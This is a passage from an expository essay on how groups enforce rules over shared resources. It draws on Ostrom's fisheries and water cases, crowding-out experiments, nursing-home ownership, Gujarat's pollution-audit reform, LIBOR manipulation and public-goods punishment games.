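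Three times in these years, when the divers heard credible rumours of outsiders poaching at the island, the navy and the local fisheries office joined their patrols. The officials did this as a favour to people they knew, since the law gave the divers no claim to the island.

In 2004 divers more than 300 kilometres away heard about the recovery and came to fish there. By then the government had replaced the local man who headed the area's fisheries office, and the official help had stopped. Members of the cooperative confronted the newcomers at least three times. They considered using force but decided against it because they, not the newcomers, would have been in trouble with the law. The members who knew the island best then started fishing there before the outsiders could take everything. In one month the island's mollusc populations fell by half. Other members turned to the coastal reserves,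 although no outsiders had gone there, because they expected the large catches from the island to bring prices down. In less than two months every member had fished in a reserve.

This could happen without the divers becoming more selfish. Suppose a patch of shellfish is worth 100 now and will be worth 150 if the divers leave it to grow. A diver does better on average by waiting if the chance that the shellfish will still be there is more than two in three. The chance was that high among 22 men who trusted one another, but it probably fell below two in three once strangers could take the shellfish at any time. Each local diver who joined in lowered the chance further for the rest.

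Friendship now made the rules harder to enforce, because members who had broken them did not want to accuse friends and relatives of doing the same. Some stopped going to meetings because they wanted to avoid particular people. Only one of the six meetings held between June 2004 and December 2005 had a quorum.

In summer 2006 the Mexican government gave the cooperative the exclusive right to fish for rock scallops in its traditional grounds. The divers then resumed monitoring the reefs, wrote new rules for the cooperative and attended meetings again. This sequence suggests that the system had broken down because the cooperative had no right to exclude outsiders. But this is a single case, and the outsiders arrived at about the same time as the fisheries chief changed, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the collapse. The evidence of revival is also weaker than the evidence of collapse,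 because it is a colleague's report about meetings and monitoring, without figures for the stocks.

The divers mainly needed somebody who could lawfully tell a stranger to leave. They had no trouble policing one another, and because all 22 men could see where everyone was diving, a government inspector would have added little.

### When outside rules weaken cooperation

The main objection to public backing is that outside rules, fines or payments may weaken people's own willingness to cooperate, an effect economists call crowding out.

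Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, tested for this in three Colombian villages. Groups of eight villagers played a game for money in which each decided how many months to spend gathering firewood. Gathering benefited the gatherer but eroded the soil and spoiled everyone's water. The group earned most if each person spent one month in the forest, while a player who cared only about his own earnings would spend about six. After several rounds without rules, some groups could talk between rounds, although each person still chose in private. Other groups had to obey a one-month limit. Each player had a one in 16 chance of being inspected in each round, and the experimenters fined anyone they caught exceeding the limit.

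The groups that talked gathered less and earned more. The groups with the official limit cut back at first, but their gathering soon increased again, and their choices became more self-interested than before the rule. Some villagers seem to have begun thinking about whether they would be caught instead of what was good for the group.

This is a poor test of strong enforcement. With a one-in-16 chance of inspection, a fine has to be more than 16 times the gain from cheating to deter a selfish player. Later experiments in Colombia also had mixed results. Rodriguez-Sickert, Guzmán and Cárdenas (2008) found in *Institutions Influence Preferences* that even a low fine could stabilise cooperation, because it stopped a few violations from provoking others to retaliate. Velez, Murphy and Stranlund (2010) combined talking with outside regulation in fishing communities in three regions, and found that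 the two reinforced each other in some places but not in general. Cardenas and Stranlund each co-wrote one of these later studies, so the different results are unlikely to come from a rival school with different methods.

The most famous example of crowding out involves parents who collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. The fine was worth less than three dollars, and the usual monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. Late pick-ups at these centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. Late pick-ups did not increase at the four centres that never introduced a fine.

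The popular explanation is that the fine turned an imposition on the staff into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered another. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child. When the fine was set at 10 shekels, they learned that the worst consequence was small. On this account, parents had overestimated the penalty, F, and the fine corrected their estimate without changing their consciences. They still knew the penalty was small after the fine ended.

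The study covered ten centres in one city and tested one very small fine, so it can't show which explanation is right or how parents would have reacted to a fine of 200 shekels. Holmås and colleagues (2010) found some support in a different setting. They studied Norwegian hospitals, some of which fined local authorities that were slow to take over the care of patients ready to leave. Patients stayed longer where the hospitals used fines. But the researchers did not assign the fines at random, so other differences between the hospitals may have contributed.

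Ostrom addressed crowding out in a 2005 essay. According to Protevi's notes (2017), she argued that outside intervention weakens people's own motives if they feel it controls them, but gives them more freedom to act and can strengthen those motives if they feel it supports them. Her argument fits the Colombian and Los Angeles cases fairly well. The Colombian limit came from outside, and the villagers had no chance to discuss it. The Los Angeles watermaster enforced limits that most users had agreed to in writing, and gave them the information they needed to trust one another.

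Her distinction is harder to use in advance. Calling an intervention controlling because cooperation fell explains nothing, so to test the idea, researchers would have to find out how people saw the intervention before observing what they did. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid has a similar difficulty. It starts with persuasion partly to avoid insulting people who mean well, but a manager who knows about the penalties further up may not experience the first conversation as friendly.

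### Backing a group's rules and replacing them

The table compares several of the cases by what the outside authority does, which is easier to observe than how people feel about the authority.

| Case | Who set the limits | Who watched | What the outside authority did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles basins | Users, by negotiation | Public watermaster and users | Bound holdouts and newcomers |
| Puerto Peñasco, 2002–04 | Divers | Divers | Helped informally, then stopped |
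| Puerto Peñasco, from 2006 | Divers and government | Divers | Granted exclusive rights and approved a plan |
| Colombian firewood game | Experimenters | Experimenters | Imposed a limit and rarely checked it |
| Nationalised forests | Government | Too few foresters | Overruled village rules |

In Los Angeles, the authority used its force mainly on people who had not agreed to the rules, and the members still had to make those rules and monitor one another. They also kept some control over the watermaster who monitored them, since they paid two-thirds of the watermaster's costs and could ask the court to appoint a replacement. In the nationalised forests, officials took over work that villagers had been doing and did it badly. One of Ostrom's design principles, recognition of a group's right to organise, rules out such takeovers, but non-interference was not enough for the divers of Puerto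 Peñasco.

The Mexican concession falls between backing self-regulation and replacing it. It protected the divers from outsiders, but in return they had to follow a government-recognised plan with closed seasons and a cap on the total catch. They still helped to assess the stocks and set their own annual quota. If officials had set the quota alone, the divers would have had less reason to collect the information or defend the quota to one another.

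Public authorities can also end up enforcing rules that are unfair to some of a group's members. Ostrom argues that when outside authorities enforce rules chosen by a winning coalition, the coalition is more likely to keep the benefits and leave the costs to others. In the earlier example of five fishers, the three who gained from a closed season had a reason to offer the two who lost by it a better deal, because they would otherwise have had to police them. State policing removes that reason. Hawthorne's officials complained of such unfairness, saying that the West Basin agreement favoured industrial companies over a city that had to supply its residents with water.

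## The case for removing the incentive to misbehave

Guards, gossip and court orders all make breaking a rule riskier. The last main position is that a group does better by giving its members little to gain from breaking the rule. In the condition for keeping a rule, this means lowering the temptation, g, instead of raising the chance of getting caught, p, or the loss to a member who is caught.

The villagers of Törbel drew lots for their stacks of timber, so no household gained by building unequal stacks. Nobody therefore had to catch or fine households for doing it.

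### Why a smaller temptation can be surer than a larger penalty

In the earlier example, the group had to catch 65 of every 100 cheats to deter a member who could gain 100. If he can gain only 20, catching 13 in 100 is enough. If he can gain nothing, the group does not need to catch anyone.

A threat may also fail if the member thinks nobody will notice, plans to leave next month, or has no money to pay a fine. These things don't matter if he would gain nothing by cheating.

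A smaller temptation also makes an enforcer's mistakes less harmful. If overgrazing brought Ostrom's herders only 0.2 units more than restraint, instead of 1, the accuracy the agency needs would fall from 75 to 55 per cent with the same fine.

People have tried to remove the gain from misbehaviour in three main ways: forbidding anyone to pocket an organisation's profits, changing who chooses and pays the person who checks on others, and separating the people who make a judgement from those who profit from it.

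### Barring anyone from pocketing the profit

A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it may not hand the surplus to the people who control it. Lawyers call this the nondistribution constraint. In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann used it as the basis for a theory of why nonprofits exist. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 2025 law article, calls his the leading economic theory on the question.

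Hansmann started from purchases whose quality the buyer cannot judge. A woman who pays for her confused father's care cannot see whether anyone turns him in bed at night. If the owner of the home dismisses a night nurse and saves 100 a day, the owner keeps the 100 and the daughter may never find out. Hansmann called this contract failure, because a contract gives little protection to someone who can't tell whether the other side has kept it. A nonprofit manager who isn't allowed to keep the 100 has less reason to dismiss the nurse. Holmen, in *The Nonprofit Theory Revisited*, quotes the economist Burton Weisbrod making a similar point in 1988, that managers of nonprofits lack the profit incentive that might tempt them to misrepresent what they sell.

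People can break the constraint itself. Hansmann acknowledged that nonprofits may pay out some of their earnings as inflated salaries and perks. But an inflated salary shows up in the accounts, while a missed night-time visit may leave no record. Someone still has to check, but the constraint gives them something easier to look for.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* objects that Hansmann's theory fits donors much better than customers. Someone who pays for famine relief abroad never sees the food, whereas a customer at least receives the service. The objection is fair for a theatre or a sports club but weaker for a nursing home, where the customer may be too ill to judge the care or complain about it.

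### What happened when profit pressure rose in nursing homes

About 70 per cent of American nursing homes are run for profit. According to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021), ample research has found lower quality in for-profit homes than in nonprofit ones. Hansmann's theory predicts this difference, but ownership was not assigned at random, so the two kinds of home may also differ in their patients or locations.

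Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied what happens when the pressure for profit increases, using nursing homes bought by private equity firms. These firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them later for more, so they have stronger short-term reasons to raise profits than most other owners. The data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674, and 4.2 million patients who came for short stays under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people.

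In a simple comparison, the death rate during the stay or in the 90 days after it rose by only 0.3 percentage points after a private equity firm bought a home, about 2 per cent of the usual rate. But the homes had also begun to take healthier patients, which would hide a decline in care. The researchers corrected for this by using distance. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, so some go to a private equity home mainly because it is closer than the alternatives. For these patients, private equity ownership raised the death rate by 11 per cent. If 15 in 100 patients would otherwise have died, that means between one and two more deaths per 100.

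The researchers also found changes that could explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient. The homes' official quality ratings fell, and their interest payments more than tripled. Quality fell mainly in homes that relied heavily on Medicare, which has the government pay for care it does not receive.

The buyers chose which homes to buy, and the researchers could only partly correct for that. Gupta and colleagues also cite two studies more favourable to private equity. One, of five chains in Ohio, found little decline in quality for long-stay residents. The other found that private equity increased nurse staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues' own results also suggest that a minority of patients did slightly better.

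The study compared private equity with other for-profit owners, so it can't show how well nonprofits would have cared for the same patients. But it does support one part of Hansmann's argument, that a stronger profit motive can harm buyers who cannot judge what they are getting. Gupta and colleagues suggest that owners would probably behave differently if government payments better aligned their interests with those of patients. Such payments would reduce the gain from skimping on care without forbidding profit.

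### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily must file an emissions audit every year. The state's High Court created this system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. On paper, an auditor who filed false reports could lose his certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, so auditors gained business by being known as lenient.

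The prices suggest that many auditors didn't do the work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000, or $200 to $300.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed the audits there in four ways:

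- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

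The colleges also checked some plants that had kept the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 73 per cent of these plants as just within the legal limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of the plants as above the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

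The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants that had kept the old system. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduced the average fall to 0.11.

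The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. These plants risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 50 per cent above it.

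The experiment therefore removed a temptation for the auditors but not for the plants. A plant still saved as much by polluting as it had before. It was more likely to get caught, but that mattered only where the regulator was likely to impose a serious penalty.

Removing the auditors' temptation was also not enough on its own. An auditor on a flat fee gains nothing from pleasing the client, but he can still pocket the fee without taking any samples, or accept a bribe. Back-checks made this riskier, and in the second year, when pay depended on accuracy, an auditor who routinely lied could lose up to 17,500 rupees per audit, more than the cheapest reports had cost on the old market.

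The sample was too small to test the four changes separately. Auditors in the new system reported more pollution even before accuracy pay began, so accuracy pay cannot explain the whole effect. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay was introduced, which suggests that this pay also helped, although the comparison between years was not randomised. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

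### Keeping judgement apart from profit: LIBOR

The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a set of interest rates meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to it, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), led by the regulator Martin Wheatley. The banks' own trade association, the British Bankers' Association, ran LIBOR. British law regulated neither the association's work on LIBOR nor the banks' submissions to it.

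For the US dollar rate, 16 banks each submitted a daily estimate of what it would have to pay to borrow. A data company discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. The banks had to use their judgement, and as they lent less to one another, they had fewer actual loans to base it on. Their traders also held contracts whose value depended on the published rate. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, investigated Barclays and reported in its *Final Notice* (2012) that the bank's traders knew each day how much they would gain or lose if the rate moved by one basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point.

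Discarding the extreme estimates reduced the temptation but didn't remove it. Suppose the 16 estimates are a quarter of a basis point apart, and the bank with the highest of the middle eight drops its estimate to the bottom of the list. Its own figure no longer counts, but a lower figure takes its place in the average, and the published rate falls by a quarter of a basis point. A trader who owes three months' interest at LIBOR on $10 billion saves $62,500. If several banks work together, they can move the rate further.

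At Barclays, staff who managed the bank's borrowing made the rate submissions, while the traders worked on other desks. But the traders could ask for the rate they wanted. Mortgage Solutions (2012), a trade publication, reports that the FSA counted at least 173 requests about dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009, 11 of them based on messages from traders outside the bank. There were at least 58 more about a similar euro rate and 26 about yen LIBOR.

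Barclays had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009. It settled with the FSA and paid a fine of £59.5 million, so these findings come from a regulator rather than a criminal court. The problem went beyond Barclays. A later FSA document describes networks of traders who tried to manipulate LIBOR to benefit "themselves and one another".

Anyone with access to the financial data services could see what each bank had submitted, but that made cheating only slightly easier to detect, because a bank could defend almost any plausible figure as its honest opinion. When the chance of detection is this low, a fine has to be enormous to deter anyone, so it is more important to separate the people who make the estimate from those who profit from it.

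The Wheatley review recommended taking LIBOR away from the trade association, requiring banks to support their estimates with records of actual transactions, and making both submission and administration regulated activities. It also recommended giving the regulator the power to prosecute people for manipulating the rate. The UK government accepted all the recommendations and changed the law. But the review concluded that replacing LIBOR quickly would endanger financial markets, so the banks kept submitting estimates. The panel of banks that submitted dollar estimates did not stop until June 2023. American markets now mostly use a rate calculated from actual overnight loans. Moving such a rate requires making real loans at the wrong price, which costs money.

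### Temptations other than profit

Separating submitters from traders would not have solved all of LIBOR's problems. During the financial crisis, journalists took a high submission as a sign that a bank was struggling to borrow. The FSA found that between September 2007 and May 2009, Barclays took this bad publicity into account in its submissions, after managers told staff to lower them. Even a bank with no derivatives traders would have had this incentive to protect its image. Daily publication created the incentive, although it should also have helped outsiders spot cheats, so the HM Treasury review proposed waiting three months before publishing each bank's figures.

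People can also misbehave out of friendship or loyalty rather than for profit. A submitter whose own pay doesn't depend on the rate may still want to help a colleague, and changing how people are paid can't easily prevent such favours.

In a nonprofit, other aims replace profit. Valentinov (2006), in *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, argues that removing the profit motive lets an organisation pursue a mission directly. If the mission is good care, patients benefit. But a hospital director who cannot keep the surplus may spend it on an impressive new building instead of more nurses, and a ban on distributing profits would not stop that.

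### Weaker incentives and weaker effort

Removing the incentive to misbehave can also remove the incentive to do a job well. Suppose the manager of a nursing home could save 100 a day by dismissing the night nurse, and another 100 by finding a cheaper laundry. An owner who keeps the profit is tempted to do both. A manager who is not allowed to keep any of it has no financial reason to do either, so the night nurse stays but the home continues to overpay for laundry.

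Organisations without shareholder control suffer from inefficiencies but survive and thrive in many industries, according to a 2025 article on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs. Its examples include most hospitals and universities, the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Organisations can evidently survive with weak profit incentives, at least when they have other reasons to work well.

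In Gujarat, the researchers replaced the reward for pleasing a client with a reward for accuracy. This is usually better than removing rewards altogether, but it only works if someone can measure what the group wants. A nurse's kindness is much harder to measure than the accuracy of a waste water test, which a second laboratory can check by testing the same water a week later.

### Who would agree to it?

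Törbel's villagers could adopt their timber lottery without an outside authority because it made every household better off. Before the draw, each had the same chance of getting any stack, so nobody gave up an advantage by agreeing. The farmers of Valencia similarly barred the officials of their water court from deciding cases that involve their own canals. This rule also benefits every farmer, since any of them might one day have a dispute with his own official.

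In Gujarat, by contrast, honest audits would mostly benefit people who breathed the air or lived downstream, while the dirtiest plants would have to pay for cleaner equipment or face penalties. The industry had gone to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never acted on them, and lost. The reformed system came from the regulator and the researchers, who also raised the money to pay the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated that the system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but a plant owner would bear part of the cost and receive little of the benefit.

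Even governments seldom change who pays auditors. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally altered the incentives of auditors hired by the firms they audit. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law on company accounts did not include the requirement. LIBOR was reformed only after a scandal. An internal review by the FSA, Britain's financial regulator at the time, concluded that the agency had been too narrowly focused in handling early information about LIBOR, partly because LIBOR was outside its formal responsibilities.

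An arrangement that lowers temptation can also disappear when somebody offers enough money. Suppose a careful owner earns 100 a year from a nursing home and a harsher one could earn 130. The harsher owner can offer more than the home is worth to the careful one. Private equity firms owned less than 1 per cent of American nursing homes in 2005 and 9 per cent in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). The nondistribution constraint gives some protection, since a nonprofit's managers are not allowed to keep the sale price. But its board may still try to change the legal form, as OpenAI's did in 2024 when it announced a move to a for-profit structure.

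### When enforcement is still needed

Reducing the gain from breaking a rule replaces enforcement only if no gain remains and nobody can restore it with a bribe or a favour. Most of the arrangements described here leave some temptation in place or create a new one.

| Arrangement | Gain it reduces | Temptation that remains | Checking still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber lottery in Törbel | Making one stack larger | Rigging the draw | Households watch the draw |
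| Nonprofit organisation | Keeping what skimping saves | High salaries, perks, prestige | Somebody examines the accounts |
| Gujarat audit reform | Pleasing the client | Skipping the work, taking bribes | Back-checks on auditors, penalties for plants |
| LIBOR reform of 2012 | Submitting a convenient estimate | Trading profit, the bank's image | Transaction records, regulator, prosecutors |

Only the timber lottery nearly eliminates the need for enforcement, though the others make enforcement cheaper. If the group in the earlier example has 100 members, it needs 65 inspections to deter a gain of 100 and 13 to deter a gain of 20. At a cost of 1 per inspection, reducing the gain from 100 to 20 saves the group 52, so the reduction is worth making if the money spent and effort lost come to less than that.

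Removing the incentive to misbehave is particularly useful when it is done for inspectors. If every inspector might take a bribe, each needs another inspector to check his work, and so on without end. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks never audited that class of plant themselves, so they had no clients there to please. But Duflo and colleagues warned that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

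## Do members punish rule-breakers well enough? Evidence from experiments

The argument for an outside enforcer assumes that group members will not pay to punish one another, because each would rather leave it to others. Since the 1990s, economists have tested this by giving small groups real money, a temptation to cheat and a way to fine cheats. Players punish more than a theory of selfish behaviour predicts. But they also fine people who did nothing wrong and take revenge on those who fined them, and the fines often destroy more money than they generate by improving behaviour.

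The argument also assumes that people count only their own gains, which is too pessimistic about most people. In *Homo cooperans* (2026), a study of 101,123 people in 125 countries, about two-thirds chose to cooperate in a two-player game with money at stake. A group is therefore likely to contain many cooperators, but also enough free riders to need a way to deal with them.

### Two games

In the public goods game, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. A player who contributes c tokens earns

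20 − c + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four players).

If all four contribute everything, each earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. The temptation g is therefore 44 − 32 = 12.

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players in a public goods game see what the others had contributed and pay to reduce their earnings, which economists call peer punishment. Contributions dwindled over ten rounds when players couldn't punish, but when they could, groups whose members stayed together came close to contributing everything. Hundreds of later experiments have copied the design.

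In a common version of the experiment, a player can pay one token to take three away from another player. If the three contributors each spend 2 tokens on punishing the free rider, he loses 18, more than the 12 he gained. If he then contributes everything in the next round, each of them earns 8 more than before. One contributor could also wipe out his gain alone by spending 5 tokens, but would do better if the other two paid. Leaving the punishment to others in this way is called second-order free riding. Selfish players who knew when the game would end would never punish, for the same reason that two selfish traders who knew they had exactly ten deals left would cheat from the first.

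The common-pool game is closer to Ostrom's fisheries. Eight players each receive 10 or 25 tokens per round and can put them into a shared resource or into another activity with a fixed return. In Ostrom's experiments, each token in the resource earned 18 − X/4 more than it would have in the other activity, where X is the number of tokens all eight players put into the resource. The group's total extra return is therefore X(18 − X/4), which peaks at 324 when the players put in 36 tokens between them. Selfish players would put in 8 each, or 64 in total, for an extra return of 128, about 39 per cent of the maximum.

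Holding more tokens makes cheating more tempting, much as a chainsaw makes it more tempting to cut too many trees than a handsaw does. Suppose the other seven players put in 4.5 tokens each on average, their equal share of 36. A player who does the same earns an extra 40.5. If he has 10 tokens, he could put them all in and earn about 76, a gain of about 36 from cheating. If he has 25, he could put in 20 and earn about 102, a gain of about 62.

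### Talk, fines and both together

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this by letting some groups talk, others fine one another, and others do both. Nobody enforced the players' agreements, and each player chose in private. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives the results for players with 25 tokens, along with results for groups that voted on whether to have fines. The figures are percentages of the largest possible yield.

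| What the group could do | Yield before the cost of fines | Yield after the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | 21 |
| Talk once | 55 | 55 |
| Talk before every round | 73 | 73 |
| Fine, without talking | 37 | 9 |
| Talk once, then fine | 85 | 67 |
| Talk once, then vote to adopt fines | 93 | 90 |

Players who could talk but not punish each other mostly kept their agreements, more often than Hobbes would have expected. They broke them 25 per cent of the time after a single conversation, and 13 per cent of the time when they could talk before every round. When players had only 10 tokens, and so had less to gain by cheating, repeated talk raised the yield from 34 to 99 per cent of the maximum.

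Talk worked by doing more than telling players what was best for the group. Ostrom describes an experiment by Moir in which the experimenter announced the best joint strategy. The players changed their behaviour in the next round, then went back to what they had done before. Players who talk can also make promises, see whether the others keep them, and scold whoever did not. In Ostrom's experiments, though, the results showed that somebody had cheated but not who, so players had to scold the whole group.

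When players could fine each other but not talk, their groups kept only 9 per cent of the possible yield after fines and the fees for imposing them, less than half of what they earned without fines. Players mostly fined heavy users of the resource, and fined more often when it cost them less, but they also fined people they suspected of having fined them. These results contradict the claim that nobody will pay to punish, but they give little support to leaving punishment to the members.

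The groups that talked and then voted for fines did best, and broke their agreements only 4 per cent of the time. That fits Ostrom's principle that members should have a say in the rules. But groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative from the start, which would have raised their 90 per cent figure. It is safer to judge what fines add by comparing groups that talked once without fines, which reached 55 per cent, with groups that talked once and had fines imposed on them, which reached 67 per cent.

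Other researchers have found that fines add less, or nothing. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes an experiment in which the payoff from each additional token varied, as in a real fishery, instead of staying constant. Peer punishment did not increase cooperation or yield, whether or not players could also talk and make informal agreements. Talk and agreements worked considerably better. Ostrom also took part in the research described in *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens from a shared resource. The benefit of talk is therefore better established than the benefit of adding fines.

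### Punishing people who cooperate

Most early experiments on peer punishment took place in a few rich Western countries. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Each group of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Punishers stayed anonymous, and each token they spent took three from the target.

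Students in all the cities punished free riders to a broadly similar extent. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which the researchers defined as fining someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. In Muscat and Athens, which had the most, students punished high contributors about as much as low ones.

When participants could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 per cent of their tokens, depending on the city. Contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common. In some cities, being able to punish did not increase cooperation.

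One reason is that antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to contribute. A fine of 18 for free riding exceeds the 12 a player gains by it. But if full contributors can expect to lose 9 to antisocial punishment, contributing reduces a player's expected fines by only 9, which is less than the gain from free riding. Ostrom's careless agency created the same problem by fining some of the innocent along with the guilty. Herrmann and colleagues found that fines did much less to make low contributors give more where antisocial punishment was more common.

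Revenge explains part of this antisocial punishment. Across the 16 cities, students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They could not see who had punished them, but they had the most reason to suspect high contributors.

Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people more readily excused things like tax evasion. This suggests that groups may be worst at policing themselves where they can rely least on the state. But the comparison rests on one set of students per city, and countries with weak courts differ from others in many ways, so it can't show that better courts would make people punish more fairly.

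### Hitting back

In a village or a trade, an offender often knows who reported him and can retaliate. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, gave players a chance to retaliate. The players, 336 students at the University of York, played 15 rounds of the public goods game, some as individuals and others in teams of three that decided together. In half of the groups, players could fine one another after each round, and anyone who was fined could immediately fine those who had fined them.

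Groups with fines contributed and earned somewhat more, but the differences were too small to rule out chance, for both individuals and teams. Players aimed their first fines fairly well. Those who had contributed less than the group average lost about five times as much to these fines as the rest did. But players who fined a low contributor faced retaliation about as severe as those who fined a high contributor.

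The teams had to discuss their decisions by text, so the researchers could read why they punished. The teams mostly fined others out of anger at low contributions, and retaliated out of anger at being fined. Few seem to have been thinking about how to improve behaviour in later rounds. This helps to explain why players punish even when it is not in their self-interest, and why they do it wastefully.

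The experiment had no groups that could punish but not retaliate, so it can't show how much harm retaliation did. Kamei and Tabero rely instead on earlier studies, which found that people punish less when they fear retaliation. Players received new identity letters each round, which made it hard to continue a feud. In a real group, grudges can last for years. The divers of Puerto Peñasco protected accusers by not naming offenders at meetings.

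### Do people punish like this outside the laboratory?

In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people pay to punish in experiments but doubted that real communities keep order this way. A player at a computer can fine a stranger by pressing a key, and often has no other way to show disapproval. Guala looked at what anthropologists and historians had written about small societies and found little evidence of individuals making serious sacrifices to punish a cheat. People gossip about an offender, mock him or avoid him, which requires little sacrifice. When they use force, they usually act together and with the community's approval.

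Many of the cases in Ostrom's book support Guala. In Törbel and Castellón, the official or the accuser received part of the fine, and in Murcia, an irrigator who stopped a cheat saved his own water, so people who punished others lost little or even gained.

Simon Gächter, who helped design the original experiment, replied that punishment should be rare wherever it works, since people who expect a fine for cheating won't cheat. He is right that a threat can matter even if nobody has to carry it out. But a community with few punishments would also fit Guala's view, so finding one doesn't show which of them is right.

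Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd and colleagues replied more directly that real punishment is often coordinated but still burdens the people who carry it out. Boyd and Sarah Mathew had studied the Turkana, herders in Kenya who go on dangerous cattle raids without any central authority. If the community agrees that a man deserted or behaved as a coward, men of his own age group may tie him up and beat him. This is a burden on both sides, and the punishers receive no salary or share of the fine.

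But the Turkana discuss the case before they beat anyone, so the example also supports Guala's point that people punish together, and the two sides nearly agree on this. A game in which each player silently fines whomever he likes is a poor model of either the Turkana or the irrigators of Valencia. Games in which players can discuss what to do are better models, and they give noticeably different results.

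### When punishment leaves a group better off

Researchers have published more than 2,500 papers on punishment and cooperation in such games, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). Most experiments varied only one or two features. If one team found that punishment helped in long games and another that it hurt in large groups, nobody could tell which feature mattered more, or what would happen in a long game with a large group.

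Alsobay, Rand and colleagues varied 14 design features at once in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025 preprint, published in *Science* in 2026). Groups had 2 to 20 players and played 1 to 30 rounds. Some could chat, some could reward one another as well as punish, and some could see what everyone else had earned. For each design, the researchers compared groups that could punish with groups that could not. The experiments were run online with 7,100 people under 360 conditions.

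The researchers first ran 320 conditions once each, to cover as many combinations as possible. They used the results to build a statistical model of when punishment helps. To test the model's predictions, they then drew 20 new designs at random and ran each with and without punishment, using 8 to 12 groups for each version.

To compare such different games, they scored each group's earnings after subtracting the cost of punishment. A score of 0 means the group earned what it would have if nobody had contributed, and 1 means it earned what it would have if everybody had contributed everything and nobody had punished. In the four-player game described above, a group would earn 80 tokens in the first case and 128 in the second. If the players contribute everything but spend 6 tokens on fines, which take another 18 from the people they fine, the group earns 104 and scores 0.5.

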